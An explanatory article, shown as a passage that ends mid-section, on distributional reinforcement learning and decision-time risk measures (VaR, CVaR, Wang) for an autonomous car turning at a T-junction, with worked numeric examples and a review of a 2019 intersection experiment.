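# Risk assessment at decision time on top of a learned driving policy, and its effect on collisions

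## Background: driving policies, returns and learned return distributions

A driving policy is a rule that maps the observed traffic situation to an action such as braking or accelerating. Here the policy is a neural network that engineers train in a simulator to maximize the reward it collects on average. In a system that uses the policy alone, the vehicle executes the network's choices unchanged. Decision-time risk assessment adds a step that scores each candidate action for risk before the vehicle acts, and can change which action it executes. A system that trains the policy first and adds this scoring afterwards has a two-step design.

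In the simplest two-step designs, the score comes from what the network has already learned about how probable each action's good and bad outcomes are. Explaining this requires some terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error using numerical rewards.

### One car at a junction

A car at the end of a side road has to turn onto a main road where the other cars have right of way. Some of their drivers will brake if the car pulls out and others will not, but the two kinds look the same. The numbers below come from a T-junction that Bernhard, Pollok and Knoll simulated in *Addressing Inherent Uncertainty* (2019), which describes an early two-step design for driving.

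The *state* at a given moment consists of the position and speed of the waiting car and the relative positions and velocities of the other cars. An *action* is one of four accelerations (−3, 0, 2 or 5 m/s²), chosen every 0.2 seconds. After each action the simulator returns a *reward*, a single number. Completing the turn adds 100 to the reward and a collision subtracts 1000. Every action also subtracts 5, to discourage delay. An *episode* is one attempt at the turn, and it ends when the car completes the turn, a collision occurs or 14 seconds have passed.

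The network's input does not include the drivers' intentions, so strictly speaking it is an observation, which is only part of the true state. The way a car has just been moving gives some evidence of what its driver intends, so Kamran, Engelgeh and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Safety Interference for Safe and Comfortable Automated Driving*, gave their network the last five observations at once.

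The *return* is the sum of all rewards from now to the end of the episode, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and is 0.95 at this junction. Since it applies every 0.2 seconds, a penalty of 1000 four seconds ahead counts as only about 360 now. A turn that takes four seconds, or 20 actions, has a return of about −26. If the car first waits for a gap and finishes after eight seconds, the return is about −74. A collision two seconds after setting off gives about −670, and sitting still until time runs out gives about −97.

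A *policy*, written $\pi$, assigns an action to every state. Its *Q-value* $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the average return when the car takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows the policy from then on. The average covers all sources of randomness, including the other drivers' behavior.

### What a deep Q-network learns

If the Q-values of the best possible policy were available, driving by them would be easy, since the car would only have to pick the action with the highest one. Those values satisfy a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

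$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action one step later, averaged over the possible outcomes.

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network trained to satisfy this condition. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues introduced it in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), where one architecture learned seven video games from screen pixels. The network takes the state as input and outputs an estimated Q-value for each action. The training program stores every transition (state, action, reward, next state) in a memory and draws random batches from it. For each sampled transition, it computes the right-hand side of the Bellman equation with an older copy of the network's weights, then adjusts the current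 weights to reduce the squared difference between this target and the current output. It also occasionally picks a random action, so that the memory includes actions the current policy would not choose.

The method is model-free, meaning that the network has no traffic simulator to predict what the red car will do next. In each situation at the junction, the trained DQN estimates the average return of each of the four accelerations, and the policy picks the acceleration with the highest estimate. Choosing by the highest average return is called *risk-neutral*.

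### How an average hides a collision

Suppose that pulling out now leads to a four-second turn 98 times out of 100 and to a collision the other two times. The returns are −26 and −670, and the average is about −39. Waiting for the gap gives −74 for certain. A risk-neutral policy therefore pulls out, and with these returns it would do so at any collision probability below about 7 percent.

The risk of collision lowers the average return by only about 13 points, and many harmless events lower it by as much. For example, a turn that takes 4.8 seconds instead of four and never ends in a collision has a return of about −40. A 2 percent chance of a crash and a delay of less than a second therefore have nearly the same effect on the average return.

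In *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2019) built a small grid world around this problem. A program has to reach a goal either along the edge of a cliff, where wind has a 5 percent chance of knocking it off, or by a detour. The cliff route has an average return of 4.8 and the detour has a certain return of 4, so a risk-neutral learner takes the cliff route and sometimes falls.

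A designer can make a learned policy more cautious by raising the penalty for collisions. Before discounting, a penalty of 1000 makes a collision as bad as 200 delays of a fifth of a second, each penalized by 5. If a collision is worse than that, the penalty should be higher. Raising it works up to a point, but it fixes the degree of caution before training, and changing it means training again. The right penalty is also hard to find, and Kamran and colleagues warn that punishing a learner for risky situations can produce highly conservative driving. If the system keeps the whole distribution of outcomes for each action, and not just the average, the designer can choose the degree of caution after training.

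### From averages to distributions

A *return distribution* gives the probability of each return that may follow an action. The distribution for pulling out at the junction has a tall peak near −26 and a small one near −670. $Z(s,a)$ denotes the random return, and its average is the Q-value.

How can a program learn such a thing, when each episode supplies only one outcome? Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, brought into deep learning an older idea, which is to drop the averaging from the Bellman equation:

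$$Z(s,a) \overset{D}{=} R(s,a) + \gamma\, Z(S',A')$$

The $D$ above the equals sign means that both sides have the same probability distribution, though their values may differ on any given occasion. Capital letters mark random quantities. The randomness on the right comes from the reward, the next state and action, and the return that follows from there.

The equation scales and shifts a return distribution. Suppose the state after the next action has a return of −20 with probability 0.98 and −650 with probability 0.02, and the action has the usual reward of −5. Multiplying both returns by 0.95 and subtracting 5 gives −24 with probability 0.98 and −622.5 with probability 0.02. The small peak remains separate, whereas a DQN would have merged it with the large one. If the traffic can develop in several ways, the program does this for each of them and mixes the resulting distributions according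 to the probability of each development.

Bellemare and colleagues proved that, for a fixed policy, repeating this operation brings any starting guess closer to the true return distribution. They also proved that this guarantee fails while the policy is still improving. The averages still converge to the right values, but the shapes of the distributions may not. In their example, one action yields exactly 0, and another yields slightly more than 1 or slightly more than −1 with equal probability. Because the averages are almost equal, a tiny error in them flips the choice of the best action, and the distribution one step earlier changes from two separate peaks to a single point at zero. Pulling out and waiting can also have nearly equal averages and very different tails, so this weakness affects decisions that matter for risk.

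### Quantiles and QR-DQN

A computer needs a finite description of the distribution. C51, the algorithm in the 2017 paper, fixes a set of possible returns and learns a probability for each, so the designer has to know the range of returns in advance. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) introduced QR-DQN, which instead fixes the probabilities and learns the returns that go with them.

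QR-DQN learns *quantiles* of the return distribution. The quantile at level $\tau$ is the value below which a fraction $\tau$ of the outcomes falls, so the quantile at 0.5 is the median. QR-DQN divides the range from 0 to 1 into $N$ equal slices and estimates the quantile at the middle of each. With four slices, the levels are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. The network has $N$ outputs per action, where a DQN has one, and their average serves as the Q-value.

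Training uses a lopsided measure of error, the quantile-regression loss. If $u$ is a sampled return minus the current estimate, the loss at level $\tau$ is

$$\rho_\tau(u) = u\,(\tau - \mathbb{1}\{u<0\})$$

where the last term is 1 if $u$ is negative and 0 otherwise. An estimate that is too low therefore has its error weighted by $\tau$, and one that is too high has it weighted by $1-\tau$. (A sentence in the paper that puts the loss into words swaps the two weights; the formula is the right guide.)

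In the simplest version of the update, each estimate $\theta_i$ takes a step that depends only on which side of it the sample fell:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \eta\,(\hat\tau_i - \mathbb{1}\{r + \gamma z' < \theta_i\})$$

Here $\hat\tau_i$ is the level, $\eta$ the step size and $z'$ a return drawn from the distribution that the network currently assigns to the next state. The example below uses $\eta = 8$ to get round numbers. The car has taken one action and received a reward of −5, and the return drawn for the next state is $z' = −40$. The target is −5 + 0.95 × (−40) = −43.

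| Level | Estimate before | Is −43 below it? | Step | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | −300 | no | +1 | −299 |
| 0.375 | −60 | no | +3 | −57 |
| 0.625 | −35 | yes | −3 | −38 |
| 0.875 | −25 | yes | −1 | −26 |

The lowest estimate rises by 1 whenever a sample lands above it and falls by 7 whenever one lands below. These changes balance when one sample in eight lands below, which makes the estimate the 0.125 quantile. If the action had ended in a collision, the target would have been −1005 and all four estimates would have dropped, the lowest by 7. A sample of −301 would also have lowered that estimate by 7, because the size of the change doesn't depend on how far below the sample lands. The estimates respond to how often bad outcomes occur, and they approach the correct values only over many samples.

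The full algorithm differs from this sketch in a few ways. It compares every quantile of the current state with every quantile of the next one, and it smooths the loss near zero so that small errors produce small corrections. For the next state, it uses the action with the highest average return. The learned distributions therefore describe future returns under risk-neutral driving, even if they are later used to drive cautiously.

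The number of quantiles also limits how rare an event the description can represent. Bernhard and colleagues used 200 quantiles per action, so the lowest level was 0.0025. A collision with a probability of one in a thousand lies entirely below that level, so the quantiles would not reflect it even if they were perfectly accurate. Dabney and colleagues likewise note that with more quantiles, the algorithm can better distinguish low-probability events at either end of the distribution.

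### Implicit quantile networks

A year later, a partly overlapping team removed the fixed levels in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018). An implicit quantile network (IQN) takes the level $\tau$ as an input alongside the state. For $\tau = 0.03$, it estimates the return below which the worst 3 percent of an action's outcomes fall. Training draws levels at random between 0 and 1 for every example and applies the same lopsided loss to them.

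The accuracy of the distribution then depends on the size of the network and the amount of training, and no longer on the number of outputs. After training, IQN can estimate the return at any quantile level. Averaging its estimates at levels drawn between 0 and some fraction $\alpha$ gives the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. This makes IQN convenient for a two-step design, though the far tail still gets little training. In the 2018 experiments, eight random levels per example were enough for most of the benefit, and at that rate a level in the lowest thousandth is drawn about once in 125 examples.

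These papers introduced the methods, but their algorithms are no longer the newest versions. Later variants force the quantiles to stay in order, because the original loss allows the estimate at 0.2 to exceed the one at 0.3. *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025) traces this line of work up to a network that learns both quantiles and a second family of statistics, called expectiles. The basic construction is still used. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026), a system for automated driving, represents returns by quantile midpoints, and *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2026) builds on IQN.

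### Two kinds of uncertainty

A wide return distribution means that the outcome is uncertain, and this uncertainty can be of two kinds. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is randomness in the situation itself. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from what the trained model has not learned, and more training data can reduce it. Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021), in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, give a driving example of each. At an intersection with a blocked view, the uncertainty is aleatoric because nobody can tell whether a car is about to emerge, however many such intersections the training data included. When a network trained only on normal traffic encounters a speeding driver, the uncertainty is epistemic, and the network's estimates for that situation are unreliable.

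Whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic depends on the information available. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which counts as random even though somebody who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance. Similarly, uncertainty about another driver's intention is aleatoric for a network that receives a single snapshot, but a few seconds of that driver's past movement can resolve part of it. Some researchers would abandon the two terms, and *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that their use in machine learning is contradictory. The distinction is still useful for the junction, as long as the network's input is specified.

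The return distribution represents aleatoric uncertainty. Bellemare and colleagues write that it describes the randomness of the interaction with the environment, "rather than some measure of uncertainty about the environment itself." A narrow distribution from a trained network is therefore not evidence that the network's estimate is reliable in that situation. Hoel and colleagues point out that neither DQN nor IQN takes epistemic uncertainty into account. To estimate it, they train several networks on different samples of the data, and disagreement between the networks indicates that this uncertainty is high.

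Clements and colleagues show that in unfamiliar situations the spread of the learned quantiles mixes the two kinds of uncertainty, because it also reflects errors in the quantiles themselves. They separate the two by comparing networks. Suppose one network puts its two quantiles at −60 and −20, and another puts them at −160 and −120. The spread of 40 within each network is aleatoric, and the gap of 100 between the networks is epistemic. In the cliff world, a cautious learner that measured risk by the plain spread of the quantiles overestimated the risk, took longer to find the detour and fell more often during training than one that separated the two kinds of uncertainty.

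A more serious doubt is whether the learned spread matches real risk even in familiar situations. Prasad tested this in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (2026) with 33 QR-DQN, C51 and IQN networks, each trained on one of three small Atari-style games. Prasad selected the states where the learned distributions showed the largest difference in risk between the two best actions, then replayed the game from those states 2,000 times per action. Depending on the game and the algorithm, the replays refuted 40 to 95 percent of the strongest differences. Some of the worst cases came from Breakout, a bat-and-ball game, after the ball was lost. All 2,000 replays had exactly the same return, yet the network gave the two actions wide and different distributions.

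The same test came out well once, in a corridor Prasad built where the program repeatedly chooses between a fixed reward and a coin flip with the same average. There the replays confirmed 97 percent of the differences, so the method can learn real risk when it is plainly visible in the input. The trouble in the games seems to come from training on targets that the network itself produces while its policy keeps changing, which fits the instability that Bellemare and colleagues had proved. At a junction where drivers may or may not yield, the risk is real, as in the corridor, but it is hard to separate from the movement of everything else, as in the games. Prasad's tests did not include driving, so until somebody runs the same check at a junction, the learned distribution is an estimate whose tail may be wrong.

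### "Offline" and "online planning"

Bernhard and colleagues call their first step "offline distribution learning". Here "offline" means only that the learning takes place before the car drives. The program interacts with a simulator throughout and chooses actions that no recording contains. In offline reinforcement learning, by contrast, a program usually learns from a fixed set of recorded data and cannot try new actions. DQN also learns from stored transitions, but its memory is not a fixed dataset because new attempts keep refilling it.

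The other term, "online planning", covers very different amounts of computation. At its simplest, the car queries its stored estimate once, gets 200 quantiles for each of the four accelerations, and ranks the four by some measure of risk, without making any new predictions. At its most demanding, a program simulates the traffic with a predictive model, tries out sequences of actions and compares their outcomes. With four actions to choose from every 0.2 seconds, there are 1,024 possible sequences for the first second alone.

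Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds of planning. Decision-time planning uses a model to select one action for the current state, often by simulating forward from it and then discarding the results. Background planning uses a model to improve a stored value estimate, which the system later looks up. Decision-time methods vary in how much they search. Some only simulate a given policy from the current state, some search exhaustively, and most modern ones search a little way ahead and use a stored estimate for the rest. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise reports that decision-time planning usually implies consulting an explicit model of the world.

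By that standard, re-scoring four actions with stored quantiles is not planning, although Bernhard and colleagues call it "online planning". Both procedures are forms of decision-time risk assessment, since either can change the action the car takes. Re-scoring takes almost no computing time but inherits every error in the stored distribution. A search can find a danger that the stored estimate missed, but only if its predictive model is roughly right about how the other drivers will behave.

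## Scoring actions by risk at the moment of decision

A trained QR-DQN supplies a return distribution for every action. To choose one action, the car's program must convert each distribution into a single number and compare the numbers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this conversion as the remaining step once the distribution is available. The formula for the conversion is called a *risk measure*. The simplest risk measure is the average, and choosing by it gives the learned policy with no added risk assessment.

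At their T-junction, Bernhard and colleagues run the following procedure every 0.2 seconds:

1. Read the positions and speeds of the cars.
2. Feed them to the trained network, which outputs 200 quantiles of the return for each of the four accelerations, 800 numbers in all.
3. Apply the risk measure to each set of 200, which leaves four scores.
4. Execute the acceleration with the highest score.
5. Read the new situation 0.2 seconds later and start again.

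The network does not change after training. Only step 3 differs from the policy alone, and it changes the driving only when the highest score and the highest average belong to different actions. In one right turn that the paper examines closely, both rules give braking at the start. After 1.2 seconds, selecting by average gives the strongest acceleration, 5 m/s², while selecting by risk score gives 2 m/s². After 2.8 seconds, both rules give 5 m/s². The car using the policy alone collided in this episode, while the car using the risk scores completed the turn.

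The stored quantiles describe risk-neutral driving, so the scores can be misleading for a car that drives cautiously, even when the network has learned its distributions perfectly.

### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

The two best-known risk measures come from finance, and both need a level $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. *Value at risk* (VaR) is simply the quantile at that level:

$$\text{VaR}_\alpha = \min\{z : P(Z \le z) \ge \alpha\}$$

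With 200 quantiles and $\alpha = 0.7$, the VaR is the 140th quantile from the bottom. The 139 quantiles below it don't affect the score, so if the lowest ten dropped from −100 to −900, the VaR would not change.

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes, includes them:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha F^{-1}(\tau)\,d\tau$$

Here $F^{-1}(\tau)$ is the quantile at level $\tau$. With 200 quantiles and $\alpha = 0.7$, CVaR is the mean of the lowest 140. The network can output quantiles in the wrong order, so it is safer to sort them first. At $\alpha = 1$, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as $\alpha$ shrinks it approaches the worst outcome.

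Bernhard and colleagues used a value of 0.7, a mild setting that averages the worst 70 percent of outcomes. Théate and Ernst (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, write that the tail is usually between 0 and 10 percent.

### Hard or gentle acceleration

Suppose a car is partway through its turn and has two options. Hard acceleration has a 0.95 probability of returning +60 and a 0.05 probability of causing a collision, which returns −900. Gentle acceleration has a 0.99 probability of returning +20 and a 0.01 probability of causing a collision. The rewards at the junction produce returns close to these round numbers. Completing the turn in one more second gives about +59, completing it in two gives about +23, and a collision after 0.6 seconds gives about −917.

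The averages are

$$0.95 \times 60 - 0.05 \times 900 = 12 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.99 \times 20 - 0.01 \times 900 = 10.8$$

so a risk-neutral policy accelerates hard and accepts five times the collision probability.

CVaR here is the mean of the lowest 140 of 200 quantiles, assuming the network has learned these distributions exactly. Hard acceleration has ten quantiles at −900 and 190 at +60, so its lowest 140 are the ten collisions and 130 good outcomes, with a mean of −8.6. Gentle acceleration has two quantiles at −900, so its lowest 140 include 138 good outcomes and have a mean of 6.9. Scoring by CVaR therefore changes the choice from hard to gentle acceleration.

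| Score | Hard | Gentle | Chosen action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 12.0 | 10.8 | hard |
| VaR at 0.7 | 60 | 20 | hard |
| CVaR at 0.7 | −8.6 | 6.9 | gentle |
| CVaR at 0.1 | −420 | −72 | gentle |
| CVaR at 0.01 | −900 | −900 | tie |
| Wang measure, $\beta = -0.2$ | −11.3 | 4.6 | gentle |

The two averages are so close that even slight caution reverses the ranking of the actions. Any $\alpha$ between 0.01 and 0.97 is enough. At $\alpha = 0.01$ the scores tie because the worst 1 percent of outcomes are all collisions for both actions, so CVaR no longer reflects that one is five times as likely to end in a crash. A smaller $\alpha$ is therefore more cautious only while it stays above the collision probabilities that the car has to compare.

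VaR at 0.7 ignores the collisions. At a low level, VaR can be useful because it works like a limit on the probability of a collision. At 0.02, hard acceleration scores −900 because its collision probability exceeds 2 percent, and gentle acceleration scores +20. But if two actions both stay under the limit, the faster one would score higher, even if its collision probability were 1.9 percent and the other's 0.1 percent.

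### A definition that fails on two outcomes

Many papers define CVaR as the average of the returns below the VaR. Bernhard and colleagues give this version, and Théate and Ernst give one that includes returns equal to the VaR. Both agree with the definition above for a smooth distribution, but neither does in the acceleration example. Hard acceleration has a VaR of +60, and its only return below that is −900. Gentle acceleration's only return below its own VaR is also −900, so the first formula scores both actions at −900. If returns equal to the VaR are included, every outcome counts, and the scores are the plain averages of 12 and 10.8.

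Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, worked out the correction. When many outcomes share the value at the boundary, the calculation should include only enough of them to fill the fraction $\alpha$. For hard acceleration at $\alpha = 0.7$, that means all of the 5 percent that are collisions and 65 of the 95 percent that are good outcomes. They also proved that the corrected score changes continuously with $\alpha$. If the calculation instead counts every return up to and including the VaR, the score of hard acceleration jumps from −900 to 12 as $\alpha$ rises past 0.05.

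A trained network rarely outputs two identical quantiles, so for its 200 values the printed formulas give nearly the same result as the mean of the lowest 140. The correction matters when someone checks the method on a small example or computes CVaR from a few simulated outcomes. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) gives such finite samples as a main reason for treating discrete distributions with care.

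An implicit quantile network can also miss rare collisions because it samples only some quantile levels. Dabney and colleagues score each action by averaging the network's estimates at 32 randomly drawn levels, which for CVaR at 0.7 lie between 0 and 0.7. If the collision probability is 1 percent, there is a 63 percent chance that none of the 32 levels falls in the lowest 1 percent, where the collisions are. Gentle acceleration would then score +20, as if it were perfectly safe. With 300 levels, the chance of missing the collisions falls to about 1 percent. Dabney and colleagues found that the number of levels made little difference in an informal test on Atari games, but a junction where the decision depends on a 1 percent event is a harder case.

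### The Wang measure

CVaR gives the worst outcomes equal weight and the best ones none. The other measure that Bernhard and colleagues tried changes the weights gradually. Shaun Wang developed it for pricing insurance, where a premium has to exceed the average loss by some margin for risk. It replaces the cumulative distribution $F$ of the return with

$$F'(x) = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(F(x)) - \beta\right)$$

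and takes the average of the new distribution as the score. $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve. The formula converts a cumulative probability into a position on that curve, shifts the position by $-\beta$ and converts it back. A negative $\beta$ is cautious.

With $\beta = -0.2$, hard acceleration's collision probability of 0.05 corresponds to the position −1.645 on the standard normal curve. Adding 0.2 gives −1.445, which corresponds to a probability of 0.074. The score is then 0.926 × 60 − 0.074 × 900, or about −11.3. For gentle acceleration, the collision probability rises from 0.01 to 0.0167 and the score is 4.6, so the car again chooses gentle acceleration.

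If the returns follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the measure shifts the mean to $\mu + \beta\sigma$ and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. Bernhard and colleagues state this shift correctly, but their printed formula has $+\beta$ where it should have $-\beta$. *A Universal Framework for Pricing Financial and Insurance Risks* (Wang, 2002) confirms that adding a positive constant inside the formula lowers the mean. The plus sign is correct for the version in *A Class of Distortion Operators For Pricing Financial and Insurance Risks* (Wang, 1999), which transforms $1 - F$ instead of $F$.

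With the sign as printed and $\beta = -0.2$, hard acceleration would score 28.8 and gentle acceleration 14.7, so a setting meant to be cautious would make the car drive more aggressively. The error seems to be only in the printed formula, because Bernhard and colleagues report that driving became conservative when $\beta$ fell below −0.4.

With 200 quantiles, CVaR at 0.7 multiplies the weights of the lowest 140 by 1.43 and sets the rest to zero. The Wang measure with $\beta = -0.2$ keeps all 200, with weights that fall from 1.75 times the original at the lowest quantile to 0.55 times at the highest. It therefore increases small collision probabilities by a larger factor than larger ones. For example, it multiplies a probability of 5 percent by about 1.5 and one of 1 percent by about 1.7, while CVaR multiplies both by 1.43.

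Wang (2001), in *A Risk Measure That Goes Beyond Coherence*, objects that VaR and CVaR ignore useful information in a large part of the distribution. CVaR at 0.7 ignores the best 30 percent of outcomes, so at a junction an action scores no higher if those outcomes are quick turns rather than ordinary ones. In one of the four scenarios in the 2019 tests, however, it was the Wang measure that left the car standing until time ran out, even though ignoring the best outcomes would seem likely to make CVaR wait too long.

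### Why not raise the collision penalty?

CVaR has a simple form when an action has only two possible outcomes, a good return $G$ and a bad return $B$. Let $p$ be the probability of the bad one and suppose that it is smaller than $\alpha$. The worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes then contains all the bad ones, with total probability $p$, and good ones with probability $\alpha - p$. Averaging over them gives

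$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{pB + (\alpha - p)G}{\alpha} = G - \frac{p}{\alpha}(G - B)$$

The ordinary average is $G - p(G - B)$, which differs from the CVaR only in lacking the factor $1/\alpha$. Applying that factor to the probability or to the loss gives the same result. At a single decision, scoring by CVaR at 0.7 is therefore the same as scoring by the average with the collision loss multiplied by 1.43.

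In the acceleration example, the loss grows from 960 to 1,371 for the hard option and from 920 to 1,314 for the gentle one, which corresponds to collision returns of −1,311 and −1,294. Setting the collision return to −1,300 for both options would give averages of −8 and 6.8, almost exactly the CVaR scores. Training the policy with a larger collision penalty might therefore make the second step unnecessary.

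Hoel and colleagues consider this alternative and give two reasons against it. Rewards of different orders of magnitude cause numerical problems that can disrupt training, and a reward function with many terms is hard to balance to get the desired behavior.

The numerical objection is stronger the more caution the designer wants. Imitating an $\alpha$ of 0.7 means raising the penalty at the junction from 1,000 to about 1,400, far less than a tenfold increase. The rewards there already range from 5 to 1,000, and QR-DQN trained smoothly on them. Imitating an $\alpha$ of 0.01 would take a penalty of around 100,000, which makes the objection reasonable. It should matter less for quantile networks than for a DQN, because the corrections in quantile regression do not grow with the size of the error, although the network still has to represent a much wider range of returns. The experiments of Hoel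 and colleagues do not test this, because they used rewards of +10 for success and −10 for collision.

CVaR does not remove the balancing problem either, because it is computed from the return, which already combines collisions and delays at a rate the designer chose. If the penalty for a collision is far too low relative to the penalty for waiting, a low $\alpha$ partly compensates, but the designer then has to tune $\alpha$ as well as that rate.

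A better argument for the second step is that retraining takes a long time. Hoel and colleagues needed 24 hours on a desktop computer to train one implicit quantile network, whereas a new $\alpha$ takes effect at the next decision. Bernhard and colleagues suggest that a car could even change its risk measure, or the measure's parameters, to suit the traffic.

The equivalence also fails with more than two outcomes. CVaR lowers the score of any action whose return varies, even if the variation has nothing to do with safety. For example, an action that never leads to a collision might return +60 or +20 with equal probability, depending on how soon a gap opens. Its average is 40, but its CVaR at 0.7 is 31.4, so a car using CVaR would instead choose an action with a certain return of +35. A larger collision penalty would not change that choice.

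CVaR can also fail to favor the cautious action where a larger collision penalty would. Suppose that, with probability 0.4, the road is clear and either acceleration returns +80. Otherwise, the returns are as before. The CVaR at 0.7 is now 21.7 for hard acceleration and 20.7 for gentle, so the car accelerates hard. The best 30 percent of outcomes, which CVaR discards, now all come from the clear road, where both actions return the same. CVaR therefore ranks the actions by their averages over the remaining outcomes, and hard acceleration has the higher average, as it did at the start. With a collision return of −1,300, the ordinary averages would favor gentle acceleration, at 36.1 against 27.2 for hard. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.1 would also restore the gentle choice.

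This reversal reflects a known difference between two theories of choice, which Dabney and colleagues summarize. Expected utility theory expresses caution by changing how much each outcome is worth, as a larger collision penalty does. One of its axioms, independence, requires that mixing the same extra possibility into two options never changes which is better. CVaR and the Wang measure instead change the probabilities of the outcomes, and they do not satisfy this axiom. People regularly violate it too, so the reversal alone does not make CVaR unreasonable. But it does mean that, at a mild setting such as 0.7, the second step may have little effect in traffic where an easy, safe outcome is fairly likely whatever the car does.

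### Axioms for risk measures

There are many ways to reweight a distribution, and some lead to absurd choices. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, argue that roboticists should first agree on the properties a risk measure must have. They consider the average too weak for safety-critical work and the worst case useless in practice, since a car that must never crash could not drive at all. Adjusting the penalties until the robot behaves well can become what they call "cost function hacking" and produce irrational behavior. Researchers in finance had already solved the same problem with axioms. In 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, replaced VaR with CVaR in its rules for market risk.

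To give the axioms a concrete meaning, Majumdar and Pavone imagine an agency that certifies robots. The owner has to deposit enough money to cover the robot's uncertain costs, and the risk measure determines how much. They propose six requirements:

- *Monotonicity*: if one robot costs at least as much as another whatever happens, its deposit is at least as large.
- *Translation invariance*: a certain extra cost raises the deposit by exactly that amount.
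- *Positive homogeneity*: doubling every cost doubles the deposit.
- *Subadditivity*: two robots together need no larger a deposit than the two need separately, because one may do well when the other does badly.
- *Comonotone additivity*: if the costs of two robots always rise and fall together, their deposits simply add up.
- *Law invariance*: two robots with the same probabilities of the same costs need the same deposit.

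CVaR satisfies all six, as do the average and the worst case. So does the Wang measure when $\beta$ is negative. VaR fails subadditivity. The average plus a multiple of the variance, a popular score in robotics, fails several, including monotonicity. (Majumdar and Pavone credit it with law invariance only, but it also satisfies translation invariance, since adding a fixed cost does not change the variance.)

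Scoring controllers by average cost plus variance violates monotonicity, because it can favor a controller whose cost is sometimes higher and never lower. Suppose one controller has a cost of 1, 2, 3 or 4 under four equally likely disturbances, and another has a cost of 2, 2, 3 or 4 under the same disturbances. The first scores 3.75 and the second 3.44, because the first controller's cost of 1 increases its variance. A robot that minimizes this score therefore picks the second controller. A car that scored its actions by average return minus variance could likewise reject an action because it sometimes led to an unusually quick turn.

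Majumdar and Pavone doubt that subadditivity and comonotone additivity apply outside high-level decisions, since both concern how risk is spread over several tasks or robots. A car choosing one acceleration has only one task. Subadditivity is also the only axiom that VaR fails, so if it does not apply at a junction, the axioms give no reason to reject VaR there. A better reason to reject it is that VaR does not measure how bad the outcomes below its level are, as the acceleration example shows.

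The axioms also don't determine how cautious a car should be. The measures that satisfy all six are exactly the weighted averages of CVaRs at different levels, so they allow anything from a risk-neutral policy to one so cautious that the car never drives. Théate and Ernst's proposed score, a weighted sum of the average return and a measure of tail risk, belongs to this family if the tail measure is CVaR. Majumdar and Pavone suggest fitting the weights to how people judge risk in the same task. Bernhard and colleagues instead chose their value of 0.7 after a coarse search over parameter values on the training scenarios.

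## The 2019 intersection experiment: fewer collisions, longer waits

Bernhard and colleagues measured the effect of the second step by running the same trained networks through the same traffic with and without it. When the car could not know how the other drivers would behave, choosing actions by CVaR instead of by average return cut the collision rate from 1.68 to 0.70 percent. The average crossing took about one second longer, and nearly all of that second came from one of the four traffic scenarios.

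### The junction and its traffic

The turning car always starts from a standstill at the same point and follows a fixed path to the right or left. Two of the four scenarios, a right turn and a left turn, have up to two other cars. The third is a left turn with up to four other cars, and the fourth is a right turn into a platoon, a row of cars driving one behind another. The number of cars varies between episodes.

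The other cars start at 29 to 36 km/h, with gaps of 6.67, 15.65 or 20.21 m between two cars in the same lane. At 9 m/s (32 km/h), these gaps pass in about 0.7, 1.7 and 2.2 seconds. The turning car can accelerate at no more than 5 m/s², so it needs at least two seconds and 10 m to reach 10 m/s. The smallest gap is barely longer than a car, and even the largest is tight for a car starting from a standstill. Whether the car can turn safely therefore depends largely on whether the driver behind the gap brakes.

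Every simulated driver follows the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula that computes a car's acceleration from its speed, its desired speed and the distance to the car ahead. Bernhard and colleagues used two versions. A *passive* driver also reacts to turning vehicles. An *aggressive* driver keeps its distance from other traffic but does not brake when the turning car is in the lane. Neither version includes randomness.

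These drivers make up two kinds of traffic. In one, all drivers are aggressive. In the other, which the paper calls mixed, the simulator picks one of the two types with equal probability at the start of each episode and assigns it to all the other cars. That choice is the only hidden information in mixed traffic. The network receives only current positions and velocities, so it has little evidence of which type was picked until another car brakes or fails to brake.

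The actions and rewards are those of the earlier junction example, and an episode that runs past 14 seconds counts as a timeout.

### Training and the choice of input

Bernhard and colleagues trained a DQN and a QR-DQN for each scenario and each kind of traffic. Both had four hidden layers of 300 units and used two common refinements of DQN training: prioritized replay, which draws the more instructive transitions from memory more often, and double DQN, which reduces overestimation of the next action's value.

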